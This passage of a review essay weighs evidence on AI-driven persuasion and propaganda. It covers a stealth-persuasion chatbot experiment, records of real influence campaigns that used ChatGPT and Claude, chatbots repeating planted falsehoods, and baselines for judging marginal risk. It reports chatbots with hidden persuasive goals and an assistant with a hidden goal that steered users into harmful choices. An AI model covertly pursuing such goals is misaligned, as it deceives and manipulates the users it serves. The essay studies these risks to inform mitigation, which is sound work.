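Nearly all these experiments put participants in a conversation whose purpose was to change their minds. A manipulator might prefer to hide that purpose inside a chatbot people use for other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered field experiment on this with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some used a custom chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and a third group used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

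One openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion, which moved them by 0.034. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects equal 21 and 1 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

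Exposure is a more likely explanation than openness for the larger effect of the open conversation. In *Just the Facts*, telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably change its effect, and it made no difference when some of Chen and colleagues' chatbots claimed to be human. The hidden chatbot could argue only when users raised economic policy, which most people do not spend much time discussing with a chatbot, while the open conversation was entirely about that subject. The open conversation also came at the end of the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade.

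On this explanation, hidden persuasion should be more effective when the user brings up the relevant decision. Sabour and colleagues' participants wanted advice on a particular choice, and the assistant with a hidden goal more than doubled the rate of harmful switches. A shopping assistant that secretly promotes one brand has a much easier task than a general chatbot that secretly promotes a view on taxes.

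A 1-point effect could still matter if the company running a very popular chatbot applied it to every user. Among 100 million users, it would be equivalent to a million changed answers, provided the result carried over. An ordinary propagandist could not do this because they don't control the chatbot.

### Effect, cost and scale

It is now well established that, per text conversation, the best commercial AI models change more minds than champion debaters and professional canvassers do. They also change more minds than campaign ads do in experiments where people have to pay attention. Much of this advantage fades within months, and it depends on people staying in the conversation.

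How much money AI saves depends on what it replaces. At £140 an hour, a ten-minute conversation with one of the canvassers in the donation experiment cost about £23. The chatbot in Chen and colleagues' Meta trials cost about 5 cents per conversation to run. Even a larger model that cost twenty times as much would come to about $1 per conversation, far less than a canvasser. But an operator who already uses a chatbot spends nearly everything on finding people to talk to it. In the Meta trials, each conversation cost $2.64 or $3.68 in total, and running the chatbot accounted for less than 2% of that.

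AI removes the limit on how many conversations an operator can hold at once, but it does not supply willing participants. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is the harder problem, and Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks that AI's lead over professionals probably does not yet extend outside the lab. Fraud is the most likely exception, because a lack of labour probably limits it more than a lack of attention does.

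The evidence contradicts the argument that people can already persuade this well by text, because no human in these experiments matched the average effect of the AI at full speed. But it supports the argument that existing tools already provide the capability, because the models that beat people were commercial products given a written prompt. This makes it harder for a new persuasion system to add anything to what a misuser can already get.

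## What have propagandists gained from AI text so far?

Researchers paid people to take part in the experiments where AI out-argued debaters and canvassers, but a propagandist has to find an audience first. Those who argue that text is not the bottleneck say most campaigns fail at this stage, so better or cheaper text should gain them little. Records of real campaigns are the best available test of this claim, although they are patchy and mostly come from the companies whose models the propagandists used.

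### Attention, credibility and lasting change

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that the latest models are very persuasive but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting people's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

Simon made an earlier version of this case in 2023 with Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, when the main worry was that AI would greatly increase the amount of misinformation. They argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, so most of the extra material would go unread. They also thought that better-made falsehoods would add little, because propagandists could already make convincing ones and often didn't bother. The second argument is now weaker than the first, because AI changes more minds per conversation than experts do.

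OpenAI reported in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that the campaigns it had removed gained no significant audience from its services. Ben Nimmo, who leads these investigations, said in a report carried by Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps propagandists produce more content and translate it, but not with their main problem, which is getting it in front of people "in a way that seems credible".

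Existing opinions seem to be less of an obstacle for propagandists than getting people's attention. In the *Science* study, the most persuasive conversations moved people who opposed the view being argued more than participants in general. Simon's claim about lasting change is better supported, since most of the effect in the contest with debaters disappeared within months.

If attention and credibility are what limit propaganda, campaigns that adopt AI text are likely to publish more, but to reach more people only if they also find a better way to distribute it.

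### One site before and after AI

Most evidence about real campaigns lacks any comparison with what the same people did without AI. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) provides one by comparing the output of the news site DCWeekly.org before and after its operators began using AI to produce articles in 2023. Journalists at the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed the site that December as part of a Russian-backed propaganda network.

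Researchers examined nearly 23,000 articles from a Russian propaganda site and found that its output had doubled after it began using AI, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as credible and convincing as the earlier ones, a result that Dolan (2025) also describes in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*.

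In the formula for expected harm, AI increased the number of attempts and left the effect on each reader about the same. Neither result measures how many people read the site, so they don't show whether its influence also doubled. If each article had as many readers as before, doubling the number of articles doubled the total readings. If the same visitors just chose from a longer list, the site gained nothing directly, though a busy site may look more like a real newspaper to someone who arrives through a link.

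The before-and-after comparison had no similar site without AI to serve as a control, so something else, such as a bigger budget, could explain part of the increase. It also covers only one site and the models of 2023. A propagandist using today's models might get better articles as well as more of them.

DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion. The DCWeekly study provides strong evidence about production but almost none about public opinion, so it does not show that AI propaganda works.

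### Campaigns that used ChatGPT

OpenAI regularly bans accounts that use ChatGPT for covert campaigns and publishes what it finds. Five campaigns appear in three of its 2026 reports: *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August), and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October).

The company rates each campaign on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised before joining OpenAI. A Category 1 campaign stays on one platform and within its own circle of accounts. A Category 2 campaign either spreads to several platforms without reaching outsiders or reaches outsiders on only one platform. A Category 3 campaign spreads to several platforms and reaches outsiders. In Category 4, the campaign has crossed into other media, such as newspapers, and in Category 5, celebrities or other prominent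 people have amplified it. A campaign reaches Category 6 if it leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or if it includes a call for violence.

| Campaign and origin | What the operators used AI for | Observed reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs (China) | Short comments, political cartoons, work reports | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| Data Center Bandwagon (China) | Comments, images, code to automate logins, work reports | No meaningful spread beyond its own activity | 2 |
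| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Posts for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram | Few views for most posts | 3 (low end) |
| Bogus Bylines (Iran): comments | Batches of comments in English and Persian | Few likes, views or replies | 2 |
| Bogus Bylines (Iran): articles | Polishing long articles, pitches to editors | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| Dark Clark (Russia) | Mostly internal reports, plus fake leaks and audio scripts | Press stories in Peru and Poland | 5 |

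The two Chinese campaigns resemble what people usually fear from AI propaganda. In Data Center Bandwagon, operators posed as Americans from various backgrounds and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. In Tech and Tariffs, they attacked US trade policy and asked for large batches of colloquial comments within a character limit. A related network posted false claims that ChatGPT had leaked its users' data. The accounts OpenAI checked in this network had few or no followers, and X suspended them.

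These operators had plenty of text, but hardly anyone read it, and they knew that was the problem. One work report they had ChatGPT edit was about how to build believable Facebook accounts, test topics and formats on different audiences, buy advertisements, and keep backup accounts in case the main ones were removed.

The International Burke Institute put much more effort into credibility. It describes itself as an expert community based in Israel, and its website has research papers, an index that praises Russia's sovereignty and a list of affiliated experts. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, reports that at least three of the listed experts were current or former experts at the council and had never heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner. The operators told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues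 that they were Russian, and they tried to place invented papers by invented authors on real academic hosting sites. AI made much of this easier, but most of the posts still got few views. The institute disputed reporting on OpenAI's findings.

### When a campaign gets into the press

Bogus Bylines is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in these records, because the same operators used the same chatbot for two kinds of propaganda. Their social media comments attracted almost no response. Their articles about the US-Iran conflict, written under the names of seven invented journalists, appeared in real publications, including one with nearly two million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The main difference was that editors with existing audiences had accepted the articles. OpenAI found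 that, among the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that got content into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

This supports the argument that distribution matters most, but it also reveals a flaw in it, because better writing can help an article get distributed. Editors decide whether to publish an article partly by how well it reads. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), Darren Linvill, a propaganda researcher at Clemson and one of Wack's co-authors, said that AI helped the Iranian operators write language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish it. For a writer with poor English, producing the text may well have been the main obstacle.

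The articles appeared at a rate of six or seven a month between July 2025 and October 2026. One fluent writer could produce that many by hand, so AI probably saved the operators from hiring one. Russia had done the same without AI. It used an invented writer to place articles in independent news sites in 2016, and in 2020 it recruited real freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for.

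The Dark Clark operation had the widest reach and relied least on AI text. Its operators used an invented person, Mia Clark, to run a supposed research platform in Latin America called the Social Research Center. The centre employed local people who apparently did not know they worked for a Russian group, and much of what it published seems to have been their own research. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. They also used it to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

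One of their reports describes an email that they claimed to have sent in May 2026, in the name of an education authority in Lima. The email told schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose legacy still divides Ukrainians and Poles. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. Nobody needs a language model to write one fake email, and this one worked because it drew on a real quarrel and named a sender that people would believe. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warns against taking the operators' claims of impact at face value.

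OpenAI concluded that the October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Someone arguing that a new text generator adds little risk can fairly cite this. It supports that argument less well when the tool is built to impersonate institutions or write in the style of a native journalist, because the more successful operators spent their effort on those tasks.

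### More operators

Even if AI does little for each campaign, it could increase the number of campaigns. Goldstein and colleagues predicted in 2023 that cheaper text would favour firms that sell propaganda as a service, and some recent cases fit that prediction. OpenAI thinks the people behind Data Center Bandwagon probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Bogus Bylines also looked like the work of a commercial contractor.

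C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the detection firm Alethea, said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* that generative AI is lowering the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer such services. This is an expert's impression, not a count. Propaganda contractors existed long before language models, and a rise in the cases AI companies publish could simply reflect more investigators or more chatbot users.

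The best-documented example of such a firm is GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose internal documents leaked to researchers at Vanderbilt University. According to the documents, GoLaxy uses generative AI to mine social media profiles and create artificial personas that adapt their messages to particular audiences. The researchers believe it used personas in Taiwan before the 2024 election, and in Hong Kong to answer opponents of the 2020 national security law. The company had also compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders.

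The profiles show an interest in the United States, and perhaps preparation, but they don't show that GoLaxy ran a campaign against anyone profiled. The alleged operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong are more serious, though the account of them doesn't say how many people they reached. Axios names DeepSeek's open-weight reasoning model among GoLaxy's tools, but DeepSeek released that model in January 2025, a year after the Taiwanese election, so GoLaxy must have used older tools for anything it did in that election. Axios could not verify the documents, and GoLaxy denies the claims.

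### What people did with Claude

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, publishes similar reports. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of misuse, including influence operations, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. State propaganda institutions were among the users. DiResta highlights Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns and plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. She also highlights a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova who used it to produce articles in bulk.

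The Iranian examples are office work, like the Dark Clark reports. Writing plans faster may help a bureaucracy run better campaigns, but a system that grades persuasive text or wins debates would not have helped with either task.

Anthropic calls what AI adds to an attack "uplift" and assesses it by speed, scale and depth. These measures suit hacking, where the attacker either gets the data or does not. One Russian espionage group used Claude to automate most of its phishing, from registering web domains to sending the emails and watching for victims who fell for them. It stole mail records from at least eight organisations in a campaign that abused the normal sign-in process for cloud email. As with other fraud, the argument about attention is not reassuring here, although the group also relied on malware and stolen passwords, and nobody has worked out how much the wording of the emails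 contributed.

### Chatbots as a channel

Propagandists may be gaining a new way to reach readers through the chatbots that people use to look things up. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video on X falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated, and researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos. The video drew more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account.

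The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when asked about it. NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, ran the tests, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes in *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. AI Overview cited sources that did not mention the matter. A reader who distrusts an anonymous post may accept the same claim as an answer from Google, so the chatbot gives the claim some of the credibility that the Burke Institute tried to fake.

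The explanation is what Microsoft researchers have called a data void. When a claim is new or obscure, there may be little reliable material about it online, so a search engine or chatbot finds mostly what the propagandist planted. Chatbots do better on well-covered events. In an example from Lawfare, they correctly identified a Russian atrocity and the Kremlin's attempts to deny responsibility. They do worse on less visible stories, such as the recurring claim that Ukrainian officials spend Western aid on villas and yachts.

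Data voids weaken the argument that text is not the bottleneck. A thousand unread articles are worthless to a propagandist on social media, but they may be valuable in a data void because a chatbot can find and repeat them. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, audited ten leading AI tools and found that they repeated false claims from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network 33% of the time. AI text would make it easier to fill many such voids, in many languages.

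The evidence for this route is still thin. Auditors ask about falsehoods they already know, so the 33% doesn't measure how often ordinary answers contain propaganda. Nobody has published how many people asked a chatbot about Talarico that morning, so the Council's view that chatbots reach a much broader audience than any meme is still a plausible guess. It is also unclear whether Storm-1516 meant to influence chatbots or benefited by accident. And AI companies can close the route by having a chatbot warn users when it has found only a few weak sources, which social media platforms can't easily match.

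### Campaigns that nobody sees

An AI company can investigate only its own users, and propagandists switch between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed to the people behind one that OpenAI had shut down the year before. No company has records of operators who run an open-weight model on their own machines. This gap could be large, because a Chinese strategy that OpenAI uncovered emphasizes such models. OpenAI could not tell why the two campaigns it exposed in June had used an American chatbot instead.

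The campaigns that investigators catch may also be the weaker ones. Suppose there are 100 campaigns, 20 skilled and 80 clumsy, and investigators catch 80% of the clumsy ones but only 20% of the skilled ones. They would expose 64 clumsy campaigns and 4 skilled ones, and anyone judging from their reports would think that about 6% of campaigns were skilled, when the true figure was 20%.

The bias could also favor successful campaigns. Campaigns that make headlines give journalists and officials a reason to investigate, while those with few followers may go unnoticed. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says that its cases are the most notable and novel ones it found, not typical misuse. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the failure of most published campaigns is only moderate evidence that unpublished ones fail.

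OpenAI has a stake in these findings because it benefits if its product looks safe, and because it wants to build data centres in the US, the subject of one of the campaigns it exposed. CyberScoop makes this point about the June report, while noting that OpenAI did not blame foreign propaganda for Americans' opposition to data centres. Evidence from outside the companies is therefore valuable even when it is less detailed. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and others who deal with propaganda in Taiwan and India. Most of the gains their interviewees described were in efficiency, such as working across languages and avoiding detection, which agrees with what OpenAI saw.

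None of these records measures persuasion. The Breakout Scale tracks how a message spreads between communities, so an article on a small website can put a campaign in Category 4, while a video that stayed on X would rank no higher than 2, even with 850,000 views. View counts don't show whether viewers believed the video or could vote in Texas. Measuring a change in opinion would require comparing people who saw a campaign with similar people who did not, as researchers did for Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter. Nobody has published such a comparison for any of the AI-assisted campaigns described here.

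## What should the added risk be measured against?

The same tool can look dangerous or harmless depending on what people compare it with. For example, the grader in the *Science* study would have greatly helped someone with only a small Llama model but offered little or nothing to someone who already had GPT-4o.

### One tool and four baselines

Suppose a university group is about to publish an open-weight model that writes unusually persuasive messages, and fraudsters would use it to steal $15 million a year. The added risk depends on how much they would have stolen without the model.

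| Baseline | Stolen per year without the new model | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $10.0 million | $5.0 million (50%) |
| The models of 2023 | $12.0 million | $3.0 million (25%) |
| Today's best open-weight model | $14.5 million | $0.5 million (3.4%) |
| A competitor's product with weak safeguards | $14.9 million | $0.1 million (0.7%) |

If the group has promised not to publish anything that adds more than 5%, the model exceeds that limit against the first two baselines but not the other two.

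These comparisons are all valid, but they measure different things. Fraudsters would still have today's tools if the group published nothing, so comparing the model with those tools shows what publishing changes. A comparison with a world without AI shows how much harm AI as a whole has added, most of which the group did not cause. If an ethics statement says "the added risk is small" without naming a baseline, readers can't tell which comparison it uses.

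Even a named baseline can be ambiguous. "Better than people" depends on which people, since AI's lead over random members of the public was twice its lead over coached debaters. A competitor's product is even harder to use as a baseline, because the comparison depends on how much help a misuser can get despite its safeguards, which the company can tighten at any time. Open-weight models provide a steadier comparison, but the baseline they set can only rise, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

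A baseline without AI is also getting harder to observe. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical rates, incident reports and expert judgement to estimate the risk without language models, then estimates how much the models add. Researchers could do the same for propaganda with records from before 2023, but tactics, platforms and audiences have changed since then for reasons unrelated to AI.

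A more recent baseline usually makes a new tool look less risky, though graders can be an exception. A grader that ranks drafts is of little use to a propagandist who writes every draft by hand, but it becomes useful once a cheap language model can write twenty at a time. Someone who assessed a grader against a world without language models could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless today.

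### Small increases that add up

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two main options: a pre-AI baseline, which excludes modern AI systems, and a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. Their review of AI developers' safety policies found that developers do not consistently say which baseline they use. Alaga and Chen worry most about a drift towards post-AI baselines, because each new model can then look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

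Suppose fraud costs $10 million a year, and developers may release any model that adds no more than 5% to the harm at the time of its release. If they release ten models in turn, and each adds 3% to the existing harm, every model meets the limit. Together, though, the ten releases raise the annual cost of fraud by about 34%, to $13.4 million (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). At this rate the harm doubles after 24 releases. If the 5% limit had applied to the total increase since the start, the second release would have exceeded it, because two increases of 3% compound to about 6.1%.

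A limit on each release also encourages developers to split a large increase into small steps. A developer with a model that would add 34% could instead release ten intermediate versions that each pass. A yearly limit for each developer would prevent this, but it would not stop ten developers from adding 3% each in the same year.

The example assumes that nothing brings the risk back down, but platforms improve their defences and people learn to recognise scams, so the harm might grow more slowly or even fall. Ten releases would also add no harm if each one added none, but few experiments could distinguish an increase of 3% from zero. In the ChangeMyView example, the group needed about 700,000 readers in each condition to detect a relative rise of 4.5%. Ten groups could therefore each run a reasonable experiment and find no significant difference, even though their releases together increased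 the harm by a third.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, calls this accumulation "risk creep" and says one irresponsible developer can raise the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says comparing a new model with existing ones can be informative, but warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily let risk grow exponentially. It especially criticizes developers who would justify each open-weight release by comparing it with their previous one.

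European transport regulators use a rule, known by the French acronym GAMAB, that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) mentions the rule as related to marginal risk, but unlike marginal risk, GAMAB permits no increase, so there is nothing to accumulate. The rule suits trains better than language models, because a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas a new open-weight model joins all the earlier ones people have already downloaded. The paper lists measuring accumulated risk across the whole industry as an unsolved problem.

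### When a competitor sets the baseline

Some AI companies' safety policies use competitors' models as a baseline for risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined the thirteen safety frameworks that AI developers had published by October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. These frameworks mainly concern catastrophes such as biological attacks, but the reasoning is the same as in an ethics statement about persuasive text.

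Anthropic's clause was the most permissive of the explicit ones the brief quotes. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the risk would be small. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to act. Its first policy, in 2023, had allowed lowering safeguards for this reason only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. OpenAI's stricter clause, added in April 2025, required OpenAI to rigorously confirm a competitor's release, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor.

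Google DeepMind's framework allowed weaker security for a model if it was no more capable than public models that also had weaker security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework a lower score for letting the company justify deployment by comparison with competitors. Microsoft and Amazon measured what a model adds to existing tools, which might include other companies' models. A model reached Meta's highest threshold if a particular catastrophe "would not occur" without it. On a literal reading, two equally dangerous models could both fall below that threshold, because if either one were absent, the other could still enable the catastrophe.

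A company can also use different baselines at different stages. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic first assessed a model's danger against a fixed 2023 baseline and applied the competitor clause only later, when deciding which safeguards to require.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these comparisons reliably. A company would have to know how capable the competitor's model is, how good that model's safeguards are, and whether lowering its own safeguards would leave the total risk unchanged. Developers struggle to judge how capable even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it said it had not yet determined whether the model definitely needed them. Companies also keep some safeguards secret, so a competitor may look more careless than it is.

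For misuse, the total risk stays the same only under conditions that often fail:

- Misusers have to know about the competitor's model. A fraudster may never have heard of it, and may use a famous chatbot that has just become more compliant.
- They have to be able to switch easily. Running an open-weight model takes more skill than opening a website.
- The two models must not be more useful together than apart. Combining them could help a fraudster considerably if one writes well and the other is good at picking the best draft.

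Even perfect assessments would not solve the problem. If every company may match the least careful one, a single company that lowers its standards can start what Williams and colleagues call a "race to the bottom". If each company instead allows itself a small increase in risk, the increases add up, as in the ten releases. Williams and colleagues note that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

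The brief recommends against treating the competitor baseline as best practice without much more analysis and public discussion. It does not call for a ban on these clauses, and it leaves detailed remedies to later briefs. The Frontier Model Forum suggests one possible remedy, which is for developers to commit to safeguards at least as strict as the current industry standard and share enough information for others to check. That would limit the damage from a single careless company but would not help if the whole industry's standards were too low.

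### "Everyone else is doing it"

Using marginal risk as the measure is also open to a moral objection, because people do not normally accept "others are reckless too" as an excuse for endangering someone. A biology laboratory whose poor security creates a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic cannot defend itself by pointing to another laboratory that is equally careless.

This example is a weaker objection to using marginal risk than it seems. If accidents at the two laboratories are independent, the second laboratory raises the monthly chance of a pandemic from 1% to 1.99%, so its marginal risk is nearly as large as the first's. Someone who calculated marginal risk correctly would therefore object to both laboratories, and would not assume that a risk is small because someone else is already taking it.

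The harder cases are those where the added risk really is small or zero. Suppose three groups independently discover the same manipulation technique, and publication by any one of them would let fraudsters steal an extra $1 million a year. Each group expects the other two to publish and correctly concludes that its own paper would add no risk. All three publish, and fraudsters steal the extra $1 million a year. The three marginal risks add up to zero, although the groups could have prevented all the harm by agreeing to wait.

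The objection is therefore partly about cooperation. Measuring marginal risk assumes that other people's behaviour is fixed, but it may depend on what each group does and on whether anyone has tried to reach an agreement. If the groups can reach one, they should compare a world in which they all publish with one in which none does. If they cannot, a group that decides not to publish may only be keeping its paper from honest readers.

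The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. Some of the bandits later feel guilty, so on the next raid each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but each bandit can now say he has harmed nobody, because no villager could notice the loss of one bean.

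Glover answered that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of a noticeable one. If it takes a hundred stolen beans to ruin a lunch, each bean is a hundredth of a ruined lunch, and a bandit who takes one from each of a hundred bowls does as much harm as one who takes a whole bowl. The principle fits persuasive text well because its effects are often spread thinly over many readers. A technique that fools one more reader in a million will look useless in an experiment, but across 100 million messages it creates about 100 more victims.

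Dividing up the harm works for the bandits because each one takes something. It works less well for the three groups, because any one of the papers would have been enough, so none makes a difference once the other two exist. Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without its negligence, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

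There are good replies to the moral objection. Most researchers and developers justify their work by its expected benefits, such as helping companies detect manipulation, as well as by how little harm it adds. A project with real benefits can be worth a small added risk. The first release of a dangerous capability may also carry most of the marginal risk, so measuring marginal risk can be a strict test for the first developer. It is a lenient test for those who follow, which is a serious weakness if many follow at once and each cites the others' releases to show that its own adds little risk.

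### Why compare at all?

An alternative is to judge absolute risk, the total expected harm, and refuse anything that takes it above a fixed limit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that this is difficult because AI developers have few past incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare, and information is divided between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about the attackers. Nobody has a reliable figure for the total harm that manipulative text causes each year, but a researcher can show two versions of a message to two groups of readers and compare the effects.

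Comparison is especially useful when one system replaces another. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI but cannot find out how often either gives the right answer. It assesses the difference between the two instead of the absolute risk of each. A company that replaces its chatbot with a less manipulative one has reduced the risk, even if it cannot say how much remains.

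A fixed baseline can also block harmless work. If the limit were a 5% increase over a world without AI, and existing models had already added 45%, nobody could publish anything that fraudsters might use, including a detector that helped them slightly less than a free chatbot. Withholding the detector would leave fraudsters as well equipped as before and deprive their targets of protection. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed standard could put careful developers at a disadvantage if others ignored it, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

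Koessler and colleagues accept marginal risk as a measure for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but they want developers to state the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. A constant percentage can also hide growth in the absolute increase. In the example of the ten releases, the first adds $300,000 a year and the tenth adds about $390,000, although both are increases of 3%.

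They also warn against including competitors' expected future releases in the baseline. If companies did this, each could behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

### What this means for a single paper

A single research group controls only one of the increments. If one of the ten groups had withheld its model, the harm would have risen by about 30% instead of 34%, which would have saved victims about $390,000 a year. That saving matters, but no single group could have kept the total increase below 5%. It is reasonable to hold each group responsible for its own share of the rise, which is less than the total but more than zero.

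Authors should compare their work with the best tool that misusers can already get, and name that tool and the date. The date matters because a system that gives misusers a new capability one year can merely save them effort a few years later. Kronfeld and colleagues' counter-propaganda system, which rewrites replies with the help of simulated readers, would have been far beyond the reach of most propagandists in 2020. Authors should also give the increase in absolute terms, such as extra people persuaded per 1,000 readers, since "10% more persuasive" could describe a rise from 1% to 1.1% or from 50% to 55%.

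It is also useful to compare systems with a fixed past baseline, though that comparison should not decide whether a particular paper is published. If every group reported how its system performed against the same 2023 model, or against messages written by the same people, readers could see how far the field had moved. They can't see this from a series of papers that each report "no significant improvement over existing models".

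Authors sometimes expect another group to publish the same result soon. If they are right, publishing first adds harm mainly by making the tool available earlier. If the tool enables $390,000 of fraud a year and a rival would release an equivalent in six months, publishing now adds roughly $195,000 of fraud. This reasoning is sound only if the rival's plans are well established and the rival is not relying on the same argument to justify its own release. Two groups in contact could agree to delay, or to publish the findings without the model.

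A published tool also becomes part of the baseline for later work. The next group can cite it as evidence that the capability is not new, and the group after that can cite both. Authors cannot prevent this, but they can avoid making it worse by checking whether the earlier tool performs as well as theirs and whether misusers can still get it. Only an organization that sees many papers, such as a conference or a funder, can notice when small increases in risk have added up to a large one.

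## How do authors and reviewers decide what to publish and release?

Conferences and funders see enough papers to notice when small risks add up, but they judge each paper separately and leave most questions about misuse to the authors. A paper on manipulative text can pass an ethics board, several peer reviewers and an editor without any of them having to decide whether the authors should release their model or data.

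### Before submission

Authors make the first judgement when they choose what to study. In the *Thorny Roses* survey, researchers said they thought about misuse mostly while discussing ideas and writing up, and less after submitting a paper. The most common precaution, which 22.7% of respondents took, was to pick tasks that seemed hard to misuse, though they did not explain how to recognise such a task.

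Only 48 of the 256 people who started the survey in spring 2022 finished it, and nearly all of those worked in Europe or North America. People who care about misuse were probably more likely to finish, so the field as a whole may take fewer precautions than the survey suggests. However, at least one respondent was unsympathetic and commented, "Please don't ruin science."

An ethics board usually has to approve research that involves human participants. In the US this is an institutional review board (IRB), and a federal regulation, 45 CFR 46.111, governs which risks it weighs. Under the regulation, reproduced in East Carolina University's *Criteria for IRB Approval*, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. A board reviewing a persuasion experiment would therefore consider whether participants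 gave consent and whether the conversations might distress them, but not what a propagandist could do with a grader trained on those conversations. If the researchers train the grader on public forum posts instead, a board may never see the project.

The rule is useful because a board that could weigh effects on public policy might block a study whose likely conclusions it disliked. But authors may mistake a board's approval for approval of the whole project.

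In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on the ChangeMyView forum to see whether they changed people's minds. The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan. When the forum's moderators objected that nobody had asked its users for consent, the researchers agreed not to publish their results. A persuasion study is rarely withheld, and this one was withheld because of how the researchers had treated their subjects. The dispute had little to do with whether others might copy the method.

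### Checklists

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, first required authors to write a broader impact statement in 2020. A year later it made the statement optional and added a checklist, ethics guidelines and an ethics review process, according to *Examining responsibility and deliberation* (2022). *AI Ethics Statements*, a study of the 2020 statements, notes that under the newer guidance authors are still expected to discuss negative impacts but can decide how.

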